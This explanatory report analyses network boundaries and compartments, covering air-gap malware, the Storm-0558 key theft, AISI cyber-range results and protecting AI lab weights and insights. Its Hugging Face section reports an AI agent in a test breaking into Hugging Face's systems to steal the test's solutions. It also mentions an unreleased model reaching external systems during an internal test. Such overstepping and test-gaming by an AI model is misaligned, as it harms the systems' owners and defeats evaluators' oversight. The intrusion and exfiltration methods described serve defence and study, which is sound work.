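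Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed. Later that year, it stopped replacing consumer keys altogether because replacing them by hand had contributed to a major outage, and no alarm warned staff that old keys were still in use. If the group stole the key during the 2021 intrusion, which began in April, retiring it on schedule would probably have made the stolen key useless. Herzberg and colleagues get the same protection from renewing shares.

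The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated. Without that alert, the other victims might not have known about the intrusion for much longer.

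Those victims also show why the recorded start of an intrusion is unreliable. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group had taken the department's data on 21 June, but logs later showed access from 6 June. Commerce could not check for itself, because nobody had collected the detailed logs for the earlier period. The board heard that the usual logs went back only 30 days, so the whole operation may have begun before 15 May, the earliest date Microsoft had published.

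Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June and almost immediately saw the group phishing to get back into the same mailboxes. Google has connected at least one entity tied to the group with the hackers behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and with the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA. An intruder with 14 years' experience of stealing login keys can use what it learned from earlier attempts in each new one.

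In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed a separate intrusion by another state's hackers, whom it calls Midnight Blizzard. They moved from a test account to executives' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which did not investigate that case, notes that they also reached source code and internal systems. Organisations often protect test systems less strictly because the data in them matters less, but this is safe only as long as nothing in the test systems has permissions on other systems.

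### Crossing an air gap

Some intruders have reached air-gapped networks, which are physically separate from other networks. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 publicly known sets of malware designed to do this. All of them attacked Windows machines, could spy, and moved data across the gap on USB drives.

Most of these toolsets work in the same way:

1. The intruder gets a foothold on a machine that is connected to the internet, often with a malicious email.
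2. A program on that machine waits for somebody to plug in a USB drive, then hides malicious code on it.
3. An employee carries the drive to the isolated network and plugs it in there.
4. The code runs, collects files and hides them on the drive.
5. The employee carries the drive back, and the connected machine sends the files to the intruder.

The code may run by itself if Windows has a suitable flaw, such as the one Stuxnet used in the way Windows handled shortcut files. Other toolsets rely on an employee opening a disguised document or installer. In the rarer cases where no connected machine was involved, ESET thinks that somebody on site prepared the drive and carried out the theft.

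An air gap still restricts the intruder after the first crossing. About half of the toolsets could only send data out, so the intruder could not give the malware new instructions. With the others, the intruder had to wait for an employee to carry each instruction in and its answer out on a drive. If that happens once a week, ten instructions that each depend on the previous answer take at least ten weeks, while an intruder on an ordinary network could send them in an afternoon.

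But isolation also slows detection. Security companies discover much of the world's malware through reports their software sends from customers' machines, and an isolated machine sends none. ESET gives this as one reason several toolsets operated for many years before anyone exposed them. In Schwartau's terms, an air gap lengthens both protection time and detection time, and it limits the loss only if protection time grows more.

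Some groups have the resources to cross air gaps repeatedly. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems* (2024) describes a group that built two separate toolsets for the purpose within five years, which ESET considers unusual. ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in late summer 2019 and again in July 2021. The group also repeatedly targeted a European government organisation from May 2022 until March 2024. These are the dates when ESET saw activity, and a single crossing may have taken much less time.

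Every toolset in ESET's survey used USB drives to transfer data, so defenders who strictly control those drives would block that method. Researchers have demonstrated stranger ways to get data out of an isolated machine, but ESET found no publicly documented attack that used one. A state facing strict USB controls might turn to a method that nobody has documented yet, or recruit someone allowed to carry drives.

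### The intrusions that nobody hears about

Public cases like these make boundaries look weaker than they are, because the public hears mainly about failures. A company that stops an intruder at its first boundary has little to report and some reason to keep quiet. Even the victims of more serious intrusions seldom talk. CBS News found no utility except Littleton that would discuss a Chinese break-in, although the FBI had told Lawler of about 200 victims.

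Undiscovered crossings have the opposite effect, because nobody can publish them. US officials told The Record that any count of Volt Typhoon's victims was probably too low. Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years* reports that Google expects companies to keep finding traces of the BRICKSTORM campaign for at least two years.

ESET's survey gives rare evidence of how many toolsets investigators may be missing. Three of its 17 toolsets are known only from leaked documents, which describe them as in operation between 2013 and 2016. ESET has never found a sample of any of them in use. If investigators found half of all such toolsets, they would still miss all three about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that they find fewer than half. The same unusually careful maker may also have built all three, which would weaken the evidence further.

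The two effects work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Suppose intruders get into 100 networks and each meets one strong boundary. Suppose also, for simplicity, that defenders discover every intruder the boundary contains. The table shows two ways the public could hear about the same nine cases.

| | Boundaries usually hold | Boundaries usually fail |
|---|---|---|
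| Intruders contained | 60 | 10 |
| Contained cases made public | 3 | 3 |
| Intruders who cross | 40 | 90 |
| Crossings discovered | 20 | 20 |
| Crossings made public | 6 | 6 |

In both columns, two thirds of the intruders in published cases crossed the boundary, but the true share is 40% in one and 90% in the other. We could not tell from more published cases which column is closer to reality without also knowing how many contained intrusions stay private and how many crossings go undiscovered.

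These cases therefore cannot provide an estimate of how often boundaries hold. The sceptics cannot use them to show that patient intruders eventually cross every boundary, and Littleton does not show that segmentation stops such intruders.

Claims about what is possible are easier to support, because one well-documented case is enough. Intruders have stayed inside networks for more than a year, and espionage groups have crossed air gaps. Intruders have also used a single key to open the email of 22 organisations.

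The pattern of intruders crossing segments through shared systems is also fairly credible. The intruders who used BRICKSTORM targeted the program that manages virtual machines, and Storm-0558 used a key that the email system trusted for every customer. Intrusions like these open many segments at once and make news, so public cases probably exaggerate how common they are. But CISA's red team, whose tests have different biases, also took over a shared control system at all five organisations.

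## Do AI-run attacks shorten the delay that boundaries buy?

People carried out nearly all the intrusions described so far, and they spent much of their time on work that an AI agent can now do. An agent is a language model that runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step. It can search a shared drive for passwords, try each one on every server, or write a program for an unfamiliar system. It can run overnight, and an intruder with enough money can run a hundred agents at once.

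Other parts of a crossing consist of waiting, which faster software doesn't shorten. CISA's 2023 team waited on a shared server until a domain administrator logged in. Its 2024 team waited weeks for a workstation to connect to another network, which never happened. An intruder facing an air gap has to wait for somebody to carry a USB drive across, and one who tries to recruit an employee has to wait for that person to decide.

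Suppose an intruder takes 60 days to cross a boundary, with 50 days spent working and ten spent waiting. An agent that works 100 times faster finishes the work in half a day, so the crossing takes 10.5 days. If only ten of the 60 days are work, the same agent still needs just over 50 days. Using a forgotten firewall exception involves almost no waiting, while crossing an air gap is almost all waiting, so automation weakens some boundaries far more than others.

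An intruder can shorten some waits by waiting in many places at once. If an administrator logs in to each machine every 30 days on average, an intruder watching one machine waits about 30 days for a login, and an intruder watching ten machines waits about three. AI agents make it easy to watch many machines, or to write to hundreds of employees until one clicks, but they can't make anyone carry a drive across an air gap more often.

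Criminals were already getting faster before agents ran whole attacks. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that their average "breakout time", the time from first access to movement onto another system, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The percentage change it reports implies an average of about 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data began leaving within four minutes of entry. The company, which sells defences against such attacks, links the change to AI, but its figures do not separate AI's effect from other causes. Breakout time also covers only the first move, which may stay inside one segment, so it does not measure the average time to cross a boundary.

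### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's internal systems while OpenAI was testing how well those models could attack software. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to steal the solutions to the test.

Hugging Face reconstructed the attack in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds for four and a half days. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* puts the agent inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half of those days.

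Most of the boundaries fell on Saturday 11 July. The company ran its programs on several clusters, which are groups of servers managed together. The times in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show how quickly the agent moved:

- At 19:53 it had full control of a machine in one cluster, and it spread to eleven machines.
- At 21:23 it joined the company's private network.
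- At 22:43 a single stolen credential gave it administrator rights over several clusters.

Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the foothold to full control of cluster machines at 4 hours and 53 minutes. Together with noze's times, this implies that the agent took control of several clusters in less than eight hours. Hatagale gives about 13 hours, probably because the two counts start at different moments.

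The agent took over the clusters together because they shared a credential, much as six sensitive systems shared one key in CISA's 2024 test. Hugging Face had mistakenly given that credential unrestricted rights, and Hatagale reports that the agent became administrator of two clusters within one second. A person with the same credential could have crossed between them nearly as fast. The agent's advantage was finding the credential over a weekend, among thousands of dead ends.

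Tailscale, which supplies the software for the private network, writes that the agent had read a store of 136 keys. One was a reusable key for adding machines to the network, and the agent used it to enrol 181 machines of its own. The network accepted each one because it had a valid key, and the agent exploited no flaw in Tailscale's software.

Some controls held. According to Hatagale, the permissions on Hugging Face's cloud account blocked every real change the agent attempted there. The agent could also write to the company's source code, but noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets that seem to contain test challenges and solutions. That small loss is weak evidence of containment, because the agent was apparently looking for those datasets.

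Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the language model that sorts the company's security alerts detected the attack through a link between several of them. But the system rated the alert's severity too low, and Hatagale reports that it therefore did not page the staff on call. Nearly 40 hours passed between the agent gaining control of several clusters and its last recorded action, which came after the security team cut the agent's network access. noze dates the removal of data to that last day, so a response on Sunday might have prevented much of it.

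Afterwards, Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced their credentials and set stricter rules on what may run in its clusters. It also stopped ordinary programs there from reaching a cloud service that issues machine credentials, according to noze. An urgent alert now pages somebody within minutes, any day of the week. Hatagale recommends a separate credential for each cluster, which would directly address the shared failure.

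Tailscale argues that nobody should keep large stores of long-lived keys, and it sells a product for avoiding them. Short-lived keys work like the renewed shares of Herzberg and colleagues, but a faster intruder requires more frequent renewal. Weekly renewal worked well in the earlier example, where capturing each server took 60 days. An intruder who needs six hours per server would almost certainly capture three within the same week, so the keys would have to expire within hours.

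### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built to be attacked. One range, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it has four segments and about 20 machines, and that AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

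AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) cites the institute's April results, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range. AISI reported that by May a newer version had completed it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. Mythos Preview also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

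An intruder can make up for some lack of patience by spending money on more computing. AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each time the computing available to a model was multiplied by the same factor, the model got about the same distance further through the range, and the researchers saw no plateau.

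Nobody was defending these networks, and their designers had planted the weaknesses. In July, AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. Under the time-based rule, response time was therefore infinite, and a model could set off any number of alerts without being stopped.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route, and published the results on 1 December 2026. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as a fictional research company with separate Windows directories for its offices, administrators and researchers. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, and software on the computers blocks suspicious programs. The agent starts without a Windows login and has to gain administrative control of the research directory. *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов.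 GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* (Antipov, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

| Range | Model | Runs completed | Median time | Median cost | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – | None |
| The Last Ones, 32 steps | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – | None |
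| Cooling Tower, 7 steps | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – | – | None |
| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 | Automatic protection on machines, no responders |
| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 | The same |
| Zero Energy, no set route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – | The same |

A fault in Zero Energy's router weakens this result as evidence about boundaries. It let the agents reach protected services and domain controllers without first breaking into the outer machines, so they could skip a boundary that AISI had meant them to cross. The 15.4 hours therefore don't measure how long it takes to get through the whole network as designed. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it worked badly in the simulation, and had disabled the models' own safeguards.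 However, Zorz reports that AISI expects that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The range had no real users either. An agent could not trick an employee or wait for a careless one, and it did not have to hide among people doing normal work. Zero Energy therefore mostly measures the active work of an intrusion rather than waiting or hiding, and it suggests that separate directories alone delay that work very little. With nobody responding to alerts, the typical GPT-6.2 Astra run compromised the research directory within a day. The median espionage intruder in Mandiant's cases stayed undiscovered for 122 days, long enough for about 190 such runs in a row.

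Known attacks by agents outside the laboratory have been cruder. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes an account of recent incidents from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where Whitehouse is chief technology officer. The agents used common tools, and none of the weaknesses was new. The centre thinks the change is in how quickly, persistently and cheaply attackers can work, often with open models that anybody can download and run.

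Open models are close behind closed ones. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched a leading closed model from February on AISI's set of 70 cyber tasks. The gap was about four months, down from six to ten in early 2025. If this gap holds, intruders could within months run an open model as capable as those that solved Zero Energy, and no company could cut them off. AISI warns that the comparison does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

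### How automation helps defenders

Fast attacks leave more traces. Most of the actions at Hugging Face achieved nothing, and Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out, about 0.3% of the total. A defender could notice any of the failed attempts. On 11 July the agent acted once every 11 seconds on average for a whole day, which no employee does, and Hatagale recommends an alert for activity at that pace. An intruder can avoid such an alert by slowing the agent down, but the attack then takes longer.

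In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Hugging Face writes that agents also increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". The company used its own agents to analyse the log and did in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Other defenders could lose time in the same way if they choose a model only after an attack has begun.

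Defenders can also search for weak boundaries before an intruder does. AISI had several AI models look for flaws in its own computing platform. One found a five-step attack that would let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Finding it cost less than £150, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Such a search can find the shared failures that kept the chance of theft high in the crossing model, however quickly defenders evicted the intruder. But an intruder can run the same search, so defenders benefit only if they run it first and fix what they find.

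### Which speed-up matters more

Under the time-based rule, equal speed-ups for attackers and defenders cancel out, so AI helps whichever side it speeds up more. The table shows the chance that an intruder gets through three boundaries before being evicted.

| Average time per crossing | Eviction in 30 days | Eviction in 3 days | Eviction in 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 4% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
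| 6 days | 58% | 4% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 hours | 98% | 79% | 4% |

The six-hour row is an illustration, though the events of 11 July suggest that such speeds are possible where boundaries are weak. An organisation that evicts intruders in 30 days is well protected against a person who needs 60 days to cross each boundary, but has almost no protection against an agent that needs six hours. Cutting eviction time to three days still leaves the agent with a 79% chance of getting through. A fourth boundary would lower that only to about 73%, and the organisation would need about 41 boundaries to get back to 4%. With the original three boundaries, it could reach 4% by cutting eviction time to three hours. Quicker eviction therefore helps far more against a fast intruder than another boundary of the same kind.

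Software has already cut detection to minutes in some places, so most of the remaining delay is often in the response. If an alert takes ten minutes to appear and two days to reach somebody who can act, a faster alert barely helps. People can respond quickly, though. Staff at the water utility in CISA's 2026 test isolated the first three workstations within 20 minutes, which is faster than the average criminal's breakout but far slower than the fastest recorded one.

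Letting software isolate machines by itself would be faster still, but it would sometimes isolate the wrong ones. If it wrongly isolated one machine in 10,000 each day, an organisation with 10,000 machines would have somebody's work interrupted about once a day. That may be tolerable for laptops, but less so for a server that a whole business depends on, like the one CISA's team captured in 2024. Such servers are often the shared control systems that an intruder most wants, so the most important machines may get the slowest response.

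Automation also makes repeated attempts cheap, and faster eviction does less to offset this. A 4% chance of success per campaign becomes about 85% over 50 independent campaigns. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, 50 campaigns would cost about $8,400, a trivial sum for an intelligence service. The real cost would be higher because the intruder needs a new foothold each time. Even so, intruders may no longer need to choose their targets as carefully as they once did.

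Boundaries that force an intruder to wait keep more of their value against AI-run attacks. Suppose a single boundary takes ten days to cross because an employee has to carry something over it, and computing can't shorten the wait. If defenders evict the intruder in three days, the intruder gets across 23% of the time, compared with 79% for three boundaries that each take six hours. If they evict the intruder in three hours, the chance of crossing the slow boundary falls to about 1%.

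## Which of an AI lab's secrets can compartments protect?

An AI developer has two kinds of secret that an intelligence service would want, model weights and algorithmic insights. Weights are files, and the developer can keep every copy on a few guarded servers. Insights are in the code, design documents, chat messages and memories of the researchers who use them.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief who gets the weights can run the model at once, while one who gets an insight still needs computing power, data and engineers, but can use it in every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before its publication would have had no working model, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

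The value of a partial theft also depends on the kind of secret. Half of a weights file is of little use, while one full copy is a total loss. Insights can be divided, because a thief who learns how a lab cleans its data doesn't also learn how it designs its models.

Weights therefore need denial, which means no intruder gets a complete copy while the model is still valuable. Delay can achieve this if it lasts until newer models have made it unremarkable. Containment helps little, and side-by-side compartments can increase the risk of theft because each site that runs the model has a full copy. If a lab runs the same model at four sites, each with an independent 5% chance of theft per year, the chance that a thief gets at least one copy in a year is about 19%.

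Containment is a realistic aim for insights. Suppose a lab has ten secret insights in ten compartments, and each cuts the computing needed for a given performance by 20%. Together they cut it by a factor of about 9.3, but a thief who gets only two cuts it by a factor of about 1.6. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the thief gains about five months of progress instead of the 26 months that all ten insights would provide.

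A thief can gain much more from one compartment if one insight matters far more than the rest. Suppose one insight cuts the computing needed by a factor of four and the other nine cut it by a factor of 1.1 each. The total reduction is about the same, but a thief who picks the right compartment gains 16 months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism, which is central to modern language models but simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

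### Five levels of attacker

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels, each meant to resist one class of operation. The 2026 study reprints them and applies the same classes to insights.

| Level | Operation it should resist | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional opportunist | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
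| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider with fewer resources | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operation by a leading state group | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

RAND makes weaker claims for its higher security levels. A level 3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year, but only a handful at level 5.

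Level 2 already requires a developer to keep weights only on servers and never on laptops, which removes many attack routes that begin with an employee's machine. No such rule is practical for insights, since researchers need them to do their work.

### A narrow way out

Model weights are so large that a slow network link can delay their theft. The time needed to copy a file out is its size in bits divided by the speed of the link. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit (a million bits) per second it takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. A ten-kilobyte training recipe is 80,000 bits and takes 0.08 seconds over the same link.

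*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) makes a limit on outbound data the last line of defence for model weights. The document is a first draft, dated March 2026, from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI developers. It aims to make level 5 protection possible by 2028 or 2029.

In this design, researchers work and run experiments in an outer compartment, a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it are further compartments called "weight enclaves", which contain only the weights and the systems that need direct access to them, for example to train or run the model. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how much data can leave per second.

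If no login can change this limit, an intruder who captures the central directory and every administrator's password still has to wait 93 days for the terabyte. That makes the limit stronger than most boundaries, which fail together when an intruder takes over a shared control system.

The draft adds other kinds of separation:

- Each enclave is in a single building, and no network connects one enclave to another. Anything too large for the outbound limit travels on encrypted disks.
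- Only tested and cryptographically signed code runs in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- Two people must authorise sensitive operations on the weights.
- Links between the outer network's sites pass through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one maker's product does not expose the traffic.
- AI chips must keep the weights hidden from the computers that host them, which today's commercial chips do only in part.

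The enclaves could still share some control systems. If one signing system approves code for all of them, an intruder who captures it can run a program in every enclave. The outbound limit would still slow the theft.

Whether 93 days is long enough depends on how quickly defenders evict the intruder. If they take 30 days on average, with the same chance of eviction every day, an intruder has about a 5% chance of finishing the copy. If they take 120 days on average, about the median time that espionage intruders went undiscovered in Mandiant's data, the chance is about 46%. An intruder who first compresses the weights to a quarter of their size, losing some quality, needs only 23 days. An intruder who is evicted on day 60 of copying the uncompressed weights keeps the 65% already copied and can come back for the rest, because the weights of a finished model do not change. A lab facing a patient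 state would therefore want a much lower limit on transfer speed. At a tenth of a megabit per second, copying the full terabyte takes about two and a half years.

But the limit also has to let legitimate work through. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that must leave the enclave. Suppose 1,000 AI agents work in the outer network, and each receives 400 bytes of text a second from a model inside. Together they need 3.2 megabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte of weights could leave in 29 days. With 100,000 agents, the link would have to be fast enough to carry the same terabyte out in about seven hours.

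This is awkward because the draft is mainly meant for a lab that is close to automating its own research. The draft suggests saving bandwidth by moving the heaviest users of data into the enclave, removing the model's written reasoning from its answers, or sending out only plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out.

A limit on the network doesn't stop someone from carrying data out on a disk. It also forces a lab with several enclaves to move large files between them on disks, which thieves could intercept.

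An intruder may not need the weights, because they could instead train a new model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), summarises the company's document of the same name. According to the post, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement in high-risk skills. If each transcript is 20 kilobytes, 10,000 of them come to 200 megabytes.

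| Outbound limit | Weights (1 terabyte) | Transcripts (200 megabytes) | Training recipe (10 kilobytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 megabits per second | 2.5 years | 4.4 hours | 0.8 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 27 minutes | 0.08 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 16 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 1,000 megabits per second | 2.2 hours | 1.6 seconds | Under 0.001 seconds |

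No usable limit on outbound data can stop an intruder from taking the recipe. A lab cannot make its insights slow to steal, so it has to keep intruders from reaching them.

### What developers say they do

Anthropic said in 2025 that it was protecting model weights by limiting outbound bandwidth and requiring two people to approve certain actions. It aimed these measures at non-state attackers. Its August 2026 report lists ten controls, according to the blog post, including outbound limits, network segmentation, two-person approval for access to weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. Administrators of its cloud systems must log in again every hour.

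The public version withholds caveats on six of the ten controls and does not identify which six. The blog post gives neither the bandwidth limit nor the size of the weights, both of which are necessary to calculate how long it would take to copy the weights out.

Anthropic says these controls are meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. It says no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard needed to stop that second group. It expects the task to get harder as it adds data centres from providers with uneven security. It also thinks blocking distillation and vetting customers more strictly will make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

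In April 2026, according to the report, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. They did not get any weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, so almost all of the exposure came before detection. Separating the weights from access to the model protected the weights, but an intruder could still use the model's abilities or try to distil them through the same key.

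OpenAI announced tighter separation on 18 August 2026 because an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal cyber test. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was restricting network access and permissions across its research systems. It also paused its largest planned run of one kind of training while it strengthened its safeguards. The access restrictions would also hinder a human intruder in the research systems.

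### Could weights in use survive two years?

In a debate in the comments on the LessWrong forum post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do*, one commenter wrote that a lab whose AI makes research ten times faster would need "state-proof" security for its weights. The commenter defined this as an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years, and thought it roughly matched RAND's highest level, level 5.

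A second commenter, who had worked in formal security, replied that no measures would provide such protection. This commenter had taken "top priority" to mean a priority for the whole Chinese state, but the first commenter explained that it meant RAND's level 5 attacker, with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The second commenter still thought it unreasonable to expect to "protect a file that's in use against it for 2 years".

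A model in use is harder to protect than a retired one. A lab could encrypt a retired model, split the key among several people and lock the disks away. A model in use has to be unencrypted inside the chips while they compute, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge, and many people and programs have to interact with it every day.

The sceptic also argued that no lab would adopt the measures RAND describes, because of the isolation and supply-chain rules. In the sceptic's experience, organisations told what high assurance required would refuse, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent. In a later reply, the sceptic favoured planning for what happens after a theft, but doubted that developers would do this either, since they would first have to accept that their defences would probably fail.

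Neither commenter offered data, but the 80% target is demanding because a lab may have more than one such enemy. If three states each mount an independent operation, each operation must have about a 93% chance of failing for the lab to have an 80% chance of keeping its weights from all three. RAND describes level 5 as offering less protection than that.

The evidence on adoption since then is mixed. Security staff from several developers helped with the 2026 draft, which includes the isolation the sceptic called a non-starter. But the draft describes something to build by 2028 or 2029, and Anthropic's statement in August suggests nobody has built it yet.

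Some models may also need less than two years of protection. On AISI's cyber tasks, an openly available model matched a leading closed one after about four months. If a thief needs a year to steal a model, anyone may be able to download a similar one by then. The availability of similar models would not help if the stolen model can automate AI research and a few months' use of it is enough to build a better one.

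### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes of attack in nine categories. They took 38 from the earlier study of weights and added six:

- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- looking over somebody's shoulder
- former employees
- drawing information out of people in conversation
- poisoned training data that makes a model collect and leak insights

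Most of these additions would be nearly useless for stealing a terabyte of weights, but they are enough to steal an idea that fits in a few sentences.

The experts the team consulted rated several routes as feasible even for a level 1 amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampering with open-source software. These attacks rely mainly on mistakes by people and organisations, so they require little skill. The experts worried most about human sources, especially employees who reveal something at a conference or a party.

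Chat systems are a weak point because people use them to explain ideas to each other. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions a reported 2023 case in which a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

An AI assistant can become a new kind of shared control system. If a coding assistant can read the whole codebase, it may reveal one team's secrets when a member of another team, or an intruder, asks it a question. At level 4, the study rules out coding assistants that run outside the lab's own systems, but an assistant inside the lab causes the same problem if it can read every compartment.

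### ALPINE and SUMMIT

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show what compartments would change by following one request through an imaginary company. The company's training team has found a recipe that saves a lot of computing. Dr Chen, on the data team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data, because her team is deciding what to collect next.

Without compartments, Dr Chen asks a colleague for what she needs on the company chat. The colleague pastes the full recipe into a channel that dozens of people can see, and Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. An intruder who takes over any of those accounts gets the recipe, and nobody can tell afterwards how many copies exist.

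At level 1, the company encrypts and logs communications and requires two-factor authentication. Dr Chen reads the recipe in the training team's document store. The systems are safer, but any employee's login still gives access to every team's secrets.

At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with people who need it. Dr Chen's manager asks the head of the training team how the data affects efficiency, and the head sends back a summary. An intruder with Dr Chen's login now gets the data team's material and that summary, but not the recipe. Few technical controls enforce this boundary, so it depends on managers' judgement.

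At level 3, the training team's compartment gets the codeword ALPINE and the data team's gets SUMMIT. Members sign a separate secrecy agreement for each compartment, and the login system controls who may enter. A researcher in ALPINE prepares the summary and sends it to SUMMIT through a logged channel. The monitoring software raises an alert because nobody has sent anything from ALPINE to SUMMIT before. An insider who asks one compartment after another for material would leave a conspicuous trail.

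At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder with full control of every SUMMIT server cannot read ALPINE's data. Two people in ALPINE must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies its recipient. The operating system tracks every document that Dr Chen bases on the summary and restricts where she can send it.

At level 5, the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, use different suppliers and never share members. Dr Chen does not know who works in ALPINE. Her request goes through administrators who are allowed to see who is asking but not the technical content. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it across on a disk, which they wipe afterwards.

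In this story, level 2 brings the biggest gain for the least effort, because the recipe is no longer passed on. Dr Chen needed only the summary to make her decision. The later levels mostly protect the same arrangement against more capable attackers.

### Does the attacker's cost grow with every compartment?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude from the level 5 case that the attacker's cost "scales with the number of compartments". The case is illustrative, and nobody has measured this at a real lab. The wider framework rests on a literature search and expert judgement. Twenty specialists took part, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten through worksheets, and the team also interviewed eight experts. Most were security specialists, and only one of the twenty listed AI research as an area of expertise. They rated how feasible attacks were and how well defences worked,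 but those ratings don't show how much a tenth compartment would add to the attacker's cost. The workshop also took place more than a year before an AI agent broke into Hugging Face.

Suppose entering one compartment costs an attacker $10 million. If nothing carries over, ten compartments cost $100 million. If the attacker can reuse half of the first effort, because they already have the tools and know how the lab works, each later compartment costs $5 million and the total is $55 million. The total still grows with each compartment, but more slowly. But if the attacker can spend $20 million to capture a system that serves all ten, that is the total cost, and it would be the same with a hundred compartments.

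The claim therefore holds only against an intruder who can't compromise anything the compartments share. At level 3, the weakest shared part may be the login system, which enforces every boundary between compartments. Level 4 introduces separate keys and, where feasible, separate key-management systems. But the transfer system that re-encrypts a summary from ALPINE's keys to SUMMIT's has to handle both, so an intruder there could read whatever passes through, though not the recipes that aren't transferred. At level 5, the administrators who route requests know who works where. An intruder who captures their records gets no technical secrets but learns whom to try to recruit.

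A lab's insights are harder to keep apart when it trains a new model, because training needs the architecture, the recipe and the prepared data in one place. The study recommends combining them only when a job needs them, which shortens the exposure, but an intruder who controls the training system at that moment could still read all of them. The finished weights can also reveal some of the techniques behind them, so stealing them from one enclave may partly undo the separation of the research teams.

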